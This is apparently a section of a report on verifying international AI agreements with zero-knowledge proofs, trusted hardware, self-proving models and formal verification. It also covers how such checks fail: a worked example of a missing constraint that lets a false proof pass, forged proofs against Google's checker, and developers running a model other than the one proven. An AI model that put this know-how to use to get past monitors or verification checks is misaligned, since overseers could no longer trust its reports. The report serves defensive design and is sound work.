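ZkAudit's models were small, and the image models had at most a few million parameters. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say it doesn't protect against manipulated training data. In an audit of a social network, for example, someone would have to establish separately that the input data was valid.

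A developer can also prove a model's test score without revealing the model's weights. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) prove each answer separately and attach the same hash of the weights to every proof. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test set total less than 100 megabytes. Users get answers immediately and can demand proofs later.

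The simplest version publishes every answer, which a reader could use to train a copy of the model or to discover things the developer did not mean to disclose. For example, the answers could show that a model recognises white men's faces much better than everyone else's, which an overall accuracy score can conceal. South and colleagues therefore describe a further proof that adds up the answers and reveals only the score. With an AI inspector, the laboratory could likewise publish a verdict for each log or only the number flagged.

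Trusted hardware can keep the tests secret from the developer, which these proofs can't do. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to an isolated part of a processor, which runs the auditor's tests on the developer's model and signs the result. Neither side sees the other's files, so a laboratory inspected this way would have no copy of the inspector to practise on.

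Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 whose 8 billion parameters were rounded to save memory. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the more precise version on a GPU. The isolated processor cost 2.2 times as much per token as an ordinary one, which cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU. They expect the overhead to be perhaps fivefold with GPUs that offer the same protection. Both sides have to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. The two sides could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and each rely on the signature they trust, but then a single broken device would be enough to leak the secrets.

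### From 2025 to 2026

Later work has made such audits easier to run and stated their limits more explicitly. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built software that guides a company and its auditor through the procedure. Generating a proof for a credit-risk model with 7,800 parameters took 0.74 seconds. They say that zero-knowledge auditing moves the need for trust instead of removing it. They warn that a company could prove things about an approved model while running another, and compare this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software behaved differently during emissions tests. With an AI inspector, each verdict has its own proof, so the equivalent risk is that the logs don't match what the laboratory did.

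Model size has become less of an obstacle. The language models in South and colleagues' tests were much smaller than the one FlashProve can handle. Xia and colleagues cite a September 2026 paper by Lim and Yong on sampled proofs for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Duddu and He's system uses trusted hardware instead, and its protections against leaks lowered the model's scores on other tasks by less than 6 percentage points.

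Most zero-knowledge inspections in nuclear arms control compare an item with a reference warhead, so they work only for warheads of the same design. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, describes a neural network trained on simulated measurements to judge whether an item is a real warhead without any reference. Inspectors no longer need to find a warhead known to be real, but they have to trust the network and the simulations. According to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), the project had cleared only its first step, and the team withheld specific data because warhead designs are classified. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the network is wrong.

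### Checking a proof instead of trusting a judge

Another way to use an AI system that neither side trusts is to have it prove that its answer is correct and have a small fixed program check the proof. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls such systems self-proving models. People write the checker by hand and prove that it is sound, so the model's training and aims don't matter. Even a hostile model with a copy of the checker's code could do little more than refuse to answer.

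Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. Suppose the question is the largest number that divides both 84 and 30. The model answers 6 and adds two numbers as proof, −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

Any number that divides 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A model that output 12 would fail because 12 doesn't divide 30, and one that output 3 could never complete the proof because every sum of this form is a multiple of 6.

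They trained a model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

| What the model learned from | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards whenever the checker accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and some of the working | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The last model was wrong 1.4% of the time, and the checker rejected every wrong answer. It also rejected another 2.6% of answers, which were right but lacked a valid proof. If an AI inspector were wrong equally often, the laboratory could still produce a valid proof of every wrong verdict.

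In theory, this works for any yes-or-no question that a program can answer using memory that grows at most polynomially with the question's length. That covers all NP statements and much more, though for the hardest questions the prover may need an infeasible amount of computation. Amit and colleagues describe one special case, AI systems that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Their training methods need a separate model for each kind of question.

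The bigger restriction is that somebody has to define the right answer precisely enough to write the checker. That is possible for "Did this run use less than 10²⁴ FLOP?" once the parties agree on what to count, but not for "Does this log show forbidden work?" Researchers can train the checker too, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), but then its soundness depends on what it has learned, and the parties must again trust a judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most work on verifying model outputs either uses the checks for training or assumes that whoever does the checking is correct.

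### Rules that tolerate a few wrong judgements

Some questions fall between these cases because a program can combine many small human judgements into one answer. In general, the checker has to repeat nearly all of those judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that the checker can repeat fewer if the answer is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share ε of the judgements change. The number of judgements to repeat is then about 1/ε, multiplied by a factor that depends on the required certainty.

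A rule might allow at most 20% of a laboratory's jobs to be research on making models more capable. An AI system labels 100,000 jobs of equal size, and people from both sides check a random sample of the labels. If the true share is 28%, the laboratory can appear to comply only if at least 8,000 labels are wrong, and 36 random checks have a 95% chance of finding one. If the true share is 20.1%, 100 wrong labels are enough, and a 95% chance of finding one takes about 3,000 checks. The checkers would see the sampled jobs, so the laboratory gives up some secrecy, but far less than if it opened all its logs.

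The protocols in Chen and colleagues' paper also cover harder cases, in which later questions depend on earlier answers. The prover has to commit to its record of the answers at the start, or it could switch between several nearly correct versions. The underlying method, an interactive proof of proximity, lets the checker reject any record that is far from a valid one after reading only a small part of it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) applies this kind of proof to testing models.

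A ban on particular experiments is not robust, because a single log entry can determine whether a laboratory complied. If the inspector reports a violation, it can cite the entry for a person to check, but no single entry can confirm a report of no violation, so the parties must rely on the inspector's judgement. Negotiators could make research restrictions much easier to check by limiting the share of a laboratory's work spent on a type of research, but this would only be suitable where one forbidden experiment would do little harm.

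## Trusting the proof system itself

The schemes described so far rely on a checker that accepts only true statements and a proof that reveals only that the statement is true. But people design and program these proof systems, and base them on unproven mathematical assumptions. A proof system has four layers, and each can fail even when the others work.

| Layer | What it does | Typical failure |
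|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Makes some calculation too hard for anyone to carry out | Somebody finds a faster method |
| Protocol | Sets out the prover's messages and the checker's tests | The written design omits a detail that its security needs |
| Encoding | Turns the claim into equations | An equation is missing, and some false claims satisfy the rest |
| Program | Carries all this out on real computers | Programmers make ordinary mistakes |

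Most of the evidence about such failures comes from digital currencies, where someone can use a false proof to steal money. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 faults in zkSNARK systems that auditors, researchers and developers had reported since 2018. They read 107 audit reports, 75 of which described faults specific to zkSNARK systems.

| Where the fault was | Faults | Let false claims pass | Blocked true claims | Leaked secrets |
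|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 99 | 94 | 5 | 0 |
| Software that compiles the equations | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Software that makes and checks proofs | 23 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Software around the proof system | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 141 | 124 | 14 | 3 |

By this count, the checker faces much more risk than the prover, but the count probably understates leaks. Some of these systems have nothing to hide and use zkSNARKs only because the proofs are short, and a leak is harder to notice than missing money.

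### A missing equation

In 95 of the 99 encoding faults, the equations allowed too much. A small example shows how this happens. Suppose an agreement caps a total at 7 units, and the proof system works mod 101. The developer has to show that 7 minus its total isn't negative, so it writes the difference using three bits, p, q and r, which can represent only the numbers from 0 to 7:

7 − total = p + 2q + 4r

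p × p = p, q × q = q, r × r = r.

The last three equations hold only if p, q and r are bits, meaning each is 0 or 1. A developer with a total of 5 has a difference of 2 and can use the bits 0, 1 and 0. A developer with a total of 9 has a difference of −2, which is 99 mod 101. No three bits represent 99, so this developer can't make a proof.

Now suppose the programmer forgot the equation p × p = p. The values 99, 0 and 0 then satisfy all the remaining equations, so the developer has a valid proof that 9 is no more than 7. The missing equation would have ruled this out, because 99 × 99 leaves a remainder of 4, not 99.

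The proof system worked correctly, since the equations it received do have a solution. Tests with honest data won't reveal the fault either, because an honest developer's proof passes with or without the missing equation. Chaliasos and colleagues note that random testing can find faults that block true claims but often misses those that let false ones through. In a proof about an AI model, the same kind of fault in the rounding step would recur in every layer. It might let a provider set an activation to any value, and so "prove" a reply that the model never produced.

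About a third of the encoding faults arose when programmers translated ordinary program logic into equations. Another quarter came from reusable sets of equations that did not check their inputs, sometimes because the programmer expected another part of the system to do so. Every equation adds to the proving time, so programmers have a reason to remove any that look unnecessary.

One remedy is software that searches for a second solution. In the example, a total of 5 should allow only the bits 0, 1 and 0, but without the missing equation, the values 2, 0 and 0 also work. Finding this second solution exposes the gap even though no false claim is involved. Such tools struggle with large sets of equations, and auditors used tools made for zkSNARKs in only five of the 75 audits.

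### Google's counting program

A zero-knowledge virtual machine proves that an ordinary program ran correctly, so most programmers don't have to write equations, though they can still make mistakes in the program.

In spring 2026, Google's Quantum AI group concluded that early quantum computers could break elliptic-curve keys, which protect many digital currencies, in as little as nine minutes. Google kept the quantum circuit (the list of operations that would do this) secret and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. A program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, confirmed the answers, and counted the operations and quantum bits. A virtual machine proved that the program had run correctly.

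Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits used mistakes in the counting program to make Google's checker accept false figures that were better than Google's own (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*). Google has corrected the program, and its scientific claims still stand.

The false proof was cryptographically indistinguishable from a real one, so nobody could have detected it by examining it. This matters for compute limits because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also plan to have a virtual machine run a program that reads a secret specification and adds up FLOPs. A mistake in that program could let a developer prove a total far below the true one.

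Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had released its program with good documentation. The parties to an agreement should therefore publish their checking programs and pay outsiders to attack them. Digital-currency projects have offered up to $500,000 for reporting a single fault. But a state that found a fault in its rival's checker would have good reason to keep it secret, so each side also needs its own people looking for faults. Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed criminal attack on a zkSNARK system, but this isn't very reassuring, since proofs that hide their inputs also make attacks hard to detect.

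The software around the proof system can undermine it too. Ten of the 13 faults of this kind came from missing checks on data. Suppose a developer has to prove every month that it stayed within a limit. If the software checks that a proof is valid but not that it refers to this month's commitments, the developer could resubmit last month's proof.

### Gaps in the protocol

Flaws in a protocol are rarer than programming mistakes but affect everyone who follows the same design. The Fiat–Shamir step, which replaces the checker's random choices with a hash, has caused several of these flaws. The hash must include every value the prover could otherwise adjust. In a family of faults known as Frozen Heart, programs omitted some of these values, which let a dishonest prover get false claims accepted. Chaliasos and colleagues trace this partly to the original papers, which described the step incompletely.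 As a result, standard implementations of Plonk, a popular proof system, had the fault.

A more basic problem is that the usual security proofs treat the hash function as truly random, which no real hash function is. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that, in a widely studied proof system based on sum-check, a prover who can choose the program can prove false claims, whichever hash function the system uses. Earlier examples of this failure all involved protocols designed to fail.

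This result is a good reason not to let the inspected side write the program alone, although it doesn't show that the system accepts false claims about ordinary programs that someone else wrote. In an AI agreement, the inspected side often knows the most about the computation and would be the natural author.

Two governments could also do without the Fiat–Shamir step. A digital currency needs thousands of strangers to check each proof, but an agreement may need only a few checkers, and each could interact with the prover directly and send random challenges it generated itself. However, a record of that exchange wouldn't convince the governments' allies, because they couldn't tell whether the challenges had really been random.

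If the parties do want single-message proofs, they can have a computer check the mathematical arguments for the protocol. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes such a check for VEIL, which adds zero knowledge to a kind of hash-based proof with about 3% more proving work. VEIL relies on thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments. Dalal had the AI model Claude write the main theorems and their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. He considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from the stated assumptions, but not a substitute for thorough expert review.

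### A slow checker beside a fast one

FlashProve, the system that proves replies from a 400-billion-parameter model, applies computer-checked mathematics to the checker as well. According to Pogorelec, the release contains a fast checker written in C++ for everyday use and a slow one written in Lean. The developers have proved in Lean that the slow checker accepts only statements covered by the protocol's soundness theorem. The two checkers gave the same answer on every test proof.

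This arrangement suits rivals, who can use the fast checker for most proofs and the slow one for a random sample and any disputed case. Even if the two checkers agree on the test proofs, they might still disagree on a proof constructed by a cheat, so the parties should treat the slow checker's answer as final.

The protocol exists as a technical paper, a Lean description and running code, and Anthropic admits that a gap remains because the developers don't promise that all three match. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper, and the release includes a visual tool to help.

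It is easy to underestimate the need to read the formal statements themselves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed and would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because it does have a proof. Of about 290 recent OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. A soundness theorem could likewise leave out an awkward kind of input, and Lean would still accept its proof.

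A second checking program doesn't help with misleading definitions. Sonny tested six small, deliberately misleading Lean files in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*. Three passed every automatic test, including one by an independently written checker, because the trick was in a definition. Only reading the definitions exposed them. An independent checker is still useful for finding faults in Lean itself, which has had at least one soundness bug.

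FlashProve's prover has no computer-checked guarantee. Whoever checks the proofs doesn't need one, since soundness covers every possible prover, but the developer who runs the prover does. If the program reused a random number or drew it from a predictable source, valid proofs could still reveal something about the weights. All three leaks in the survey came from software that makes and checks proofs.

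Recent work suggests that the gap between protocol and code can be closed. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of Signal, a widely used encrypted messaging system. The proofs connect the protocol's guarantees to the machine code that a processor runs, without changes to Signal's code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specification and a description of how the processor behaves.

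Nobody needs to trust the AI agents that wrote the 6.5 million lines, because Lean checks every step. Two rivals could each assign a team to read the 26,000 lines, though that is still much longer than a short checking program. Proofs of this kind used to take experts years for one piece of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Nobody has yet reported such a proof for FlashProve's fast checker, but the effort required no longer seems a serious obstacle.

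### Trusted setup

Some proof systems are secure only if a secret number used in their setup is destroyed. During setup, someone picks a random number s and publishes values calculated from it that don't reveal s. The prover and checker use these values, but anyone who knows s can make proofs of false claims that the checker will accept. Groth16, the system with the shortest proofs, needs a new setup for each set of equations, so the parties would have to repeat it whenever they changed a rule. One Plonk setup can serve many sets of equations.

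Nobody can prove they have forgotten a number, so several parties usually create the secret s together. If one contributes 6 and the next 7, s is 42, but each sees only its own factor and the disguised values. They would have to combine their factors to find s.

This works well between two rivals. A checker that has destroyed its own factor knows that the prover can't have s, even if the prover kept its own. Other countries can be less confident, because the two rivals could have pooled their factors. Any country that wants to rely on the proofs should therefore contribute its own factor.

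Systems based on hash functions avoid this problem because all their public values come from an open procedure. Their proofs are larger and take longer to check. That matters for a digital currency, where many computers check every proof, but an inspector can easily handle FlashProve's 19-megabyte proofs. The parties to an AI agreement therefore have little reason to accept a trusted setup.

A proof could still depend on a trusted setup without the parties noticing. Developers often shrink a hash-based proof by wrapping it in a Groth16 proof that the original passed verification. Chaliasos and colleagues point out that the combination is only as trustworthy as its weakest part, so the wrapper brings back the setup's risk. Google's proof, which supported a warning about elliptic curves, had a Groth16 wrapper and therefore relied on the security of elliptic curves itself. The parties to an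 agreement can avoid the wrapper's risks by asking for the original, unwrapped proof.

### Weaknesses found by AI

An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a point to itself n times is quick even when n has dozens of digits, but nobody has published a practical way to recover n from the result on an ordinary computer. Many proof systems, including Groth16, rely on the difficulty of such problems, which a large quantum computer could solve.

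Hash-based proofs rely on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. Known quantum methods make this somewhat easier but don't break a good hash function, and using a longer hash offsets the gain. Razzaq reports that FlashProve uses hash functions and that Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum computers for this reason.

AI now poses a more immediate threat to some older assumptions. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, and they are moving their own systems to the US government's post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, Anthropic's *Joint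 statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) had committed eight large companies to supporting a faster switch.

The companies say that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The standards are mainly meant to replace elliptic-curve methods and RSA, an older method based on factoring large numbers, so the weaknesses may be in one of these, though this is a guess. Nothing public links the weaknesses to any proof system. Hash functions seem safe, because several of the unaffected standards use SHA-3 internally.

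A "post-quantum" label doesn't guarantee security, though. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude had helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a newer signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

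The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that this was the best time for AI to become good at such work, because the world is choosing its new algorithms now and the ones that survive will deserve more confidence. He allowed for two bad outcomes. AI might undermine all the hard problems, or we might live in what theorists call Minicrypt, a world with secure one-way functions (easy to compute and hard to reverse) but no secure public-key encryption. Hash-based proofs would have a good chance of surviving in Minicrypt, although they need hash functions with a somewhat stronger property than it guarantees.

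For an agreement between rivals, the most worrying possibility is that one side finds a weakness in the proof system and keeps it secret. A state with better AI could then produce proofs of false claims that pass its rival's checks. The companies' discoveries show that this concern is realistic, since they knew of the weaknesses before the public did. The best protection is to rely on simple, long-studied assumptions, which favours hash functions over newer mathematics.

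Even an openly announced weakness may start a dispute, because a state might exaggerate it to get out of its obligations. In Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that a complete attack is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the attacker's program and see whether it recovers the keys. But an attack that only makes a very long calculation somewhat shorter is hard to check. A Lean proof helps, though experts must again confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. The parties would need to agree in advance on who decides that a proof system is no longer safe, and on what replaces it.

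### What a later break would expose

A weakness discovered years after a proof can affect secrecy and soundness in opposite ways. A common type of commitment shows why. To commit to a number m, the developer picks a random number r and publishes

2ᵐ × 3ʳ mod 23.

The pairs m = 5, r = 4 and m = 6, r = 8 both give 16. Every m from 0 to 10 has some r that gives 16, so no one can learn anything about m from the published value, even with unlimited computing power. But a developer who could find both pairs could commit to 5 and later claim to have committed to 6. Finding the second pair requires knowing that 3 is 2⁸ mod 23. Anyone can work that out for such small numbers, but real systems use elliptic curves on which the same calculation is infeasible.

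If someone finds a quick method, commitments like this one stop being binding but still hide their contents. Groth16 proofs can likewise be forged but still hide the secret data, because they are perfectly zero-knowledge. By contrast, a rival that receives a developer's encrypted file can store it and read it once the encryption fails. A proof that is only computationally zero-knowledge carries the same risk.

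| | Soundness | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| When a break does harm | While checkers still accept proofs from the broken system | As long as anyone keeps a copy of the proof |
| What the parties can do afterwards | Prove the claims again with another system | Nothing |

If someone discovers a way to forge proofs in 2035, that doesn't make a proof from 2027 false, provided that nobody had the method in 2027. But the old proof loses its value as evidence unless the parties can show that it existed before the discovery. To prove the same claim again, the developer needs the committed data, and the original commitment must still be binding. The parties should therefore use hash functions for the commitments, even if the proof system isn't based on hashes, and agree on how long to keep the data.

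Hash-based proofs also rely on their hash function to keep data secret. The most likely failure would be a method for finding two inputs with the same hash, but this wouldn't by itself reveal data hidden using long random numbers.

Secrets also differ in how long they need protection. A model's weights lose much of their value within a few years as better models appear, while a warhead design must stay secret for decades. So a developer might accept a small risk of exposure in 2040 that a nuclear state would not.

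Finally, a secure proof doesn't protect the signatures it relies on. If a power meter signs its readings with a signature scheme that is later broken, an operator could invent readings and produce valid proofs about them. The parties would then have to replace the keys in every meter and chip, which takes longer than updating a checker. New devices should use a post-quantum signature from the start.

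### Separate checkers for each side

The rule for checking a proof is public, so each side can write its own checking program and run it on its own computers. Neither side then has to worry that the other supplied a program with a hidden way to accept false proofs. Each can also run both programs on the same proofs, and if the results differ, at least one program has a mistake.

Separate checkers catch only mistakes that the two teams don't share. In the survey, 16 of the 141 faults were in the software that checks proofs, and a second program might have exposed many of these. The 99 faults in the equations would have passed both checkers, because both would have tested the same equations. In the case of Frozen Heart, separate teams made the same mistake after reading the same incomplete papers.

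The parties would gain more if each also translated the agreement's rules into equations independently. The developer would then have to satisfy both versions, so a gap in one would matter only if the other had it too. This adds very little work for a running counter, but it could double the work of proving a large model's arithmetic. In that case, the two sides might instead compare their equations and settle every difference before the agreement starts.

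Some digital-currency projects go further and experiment with requiring proofs from two different systems. This again affects soundness and secrecy in opposite ways. Suppose each system has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that lets false claims pass and a 5% chance of one that leaks secrets, and that the two systems' flaws are independent. A cheater now has to defeat both systems, so the chance that cheating is possible falls to 0.25%. But a leak in either system exposes the secret, and the chance of that rises to 9.75%. The checker would want the second proof, and the developer would resist it unless the second system's secrecy was more certain than its soundness.
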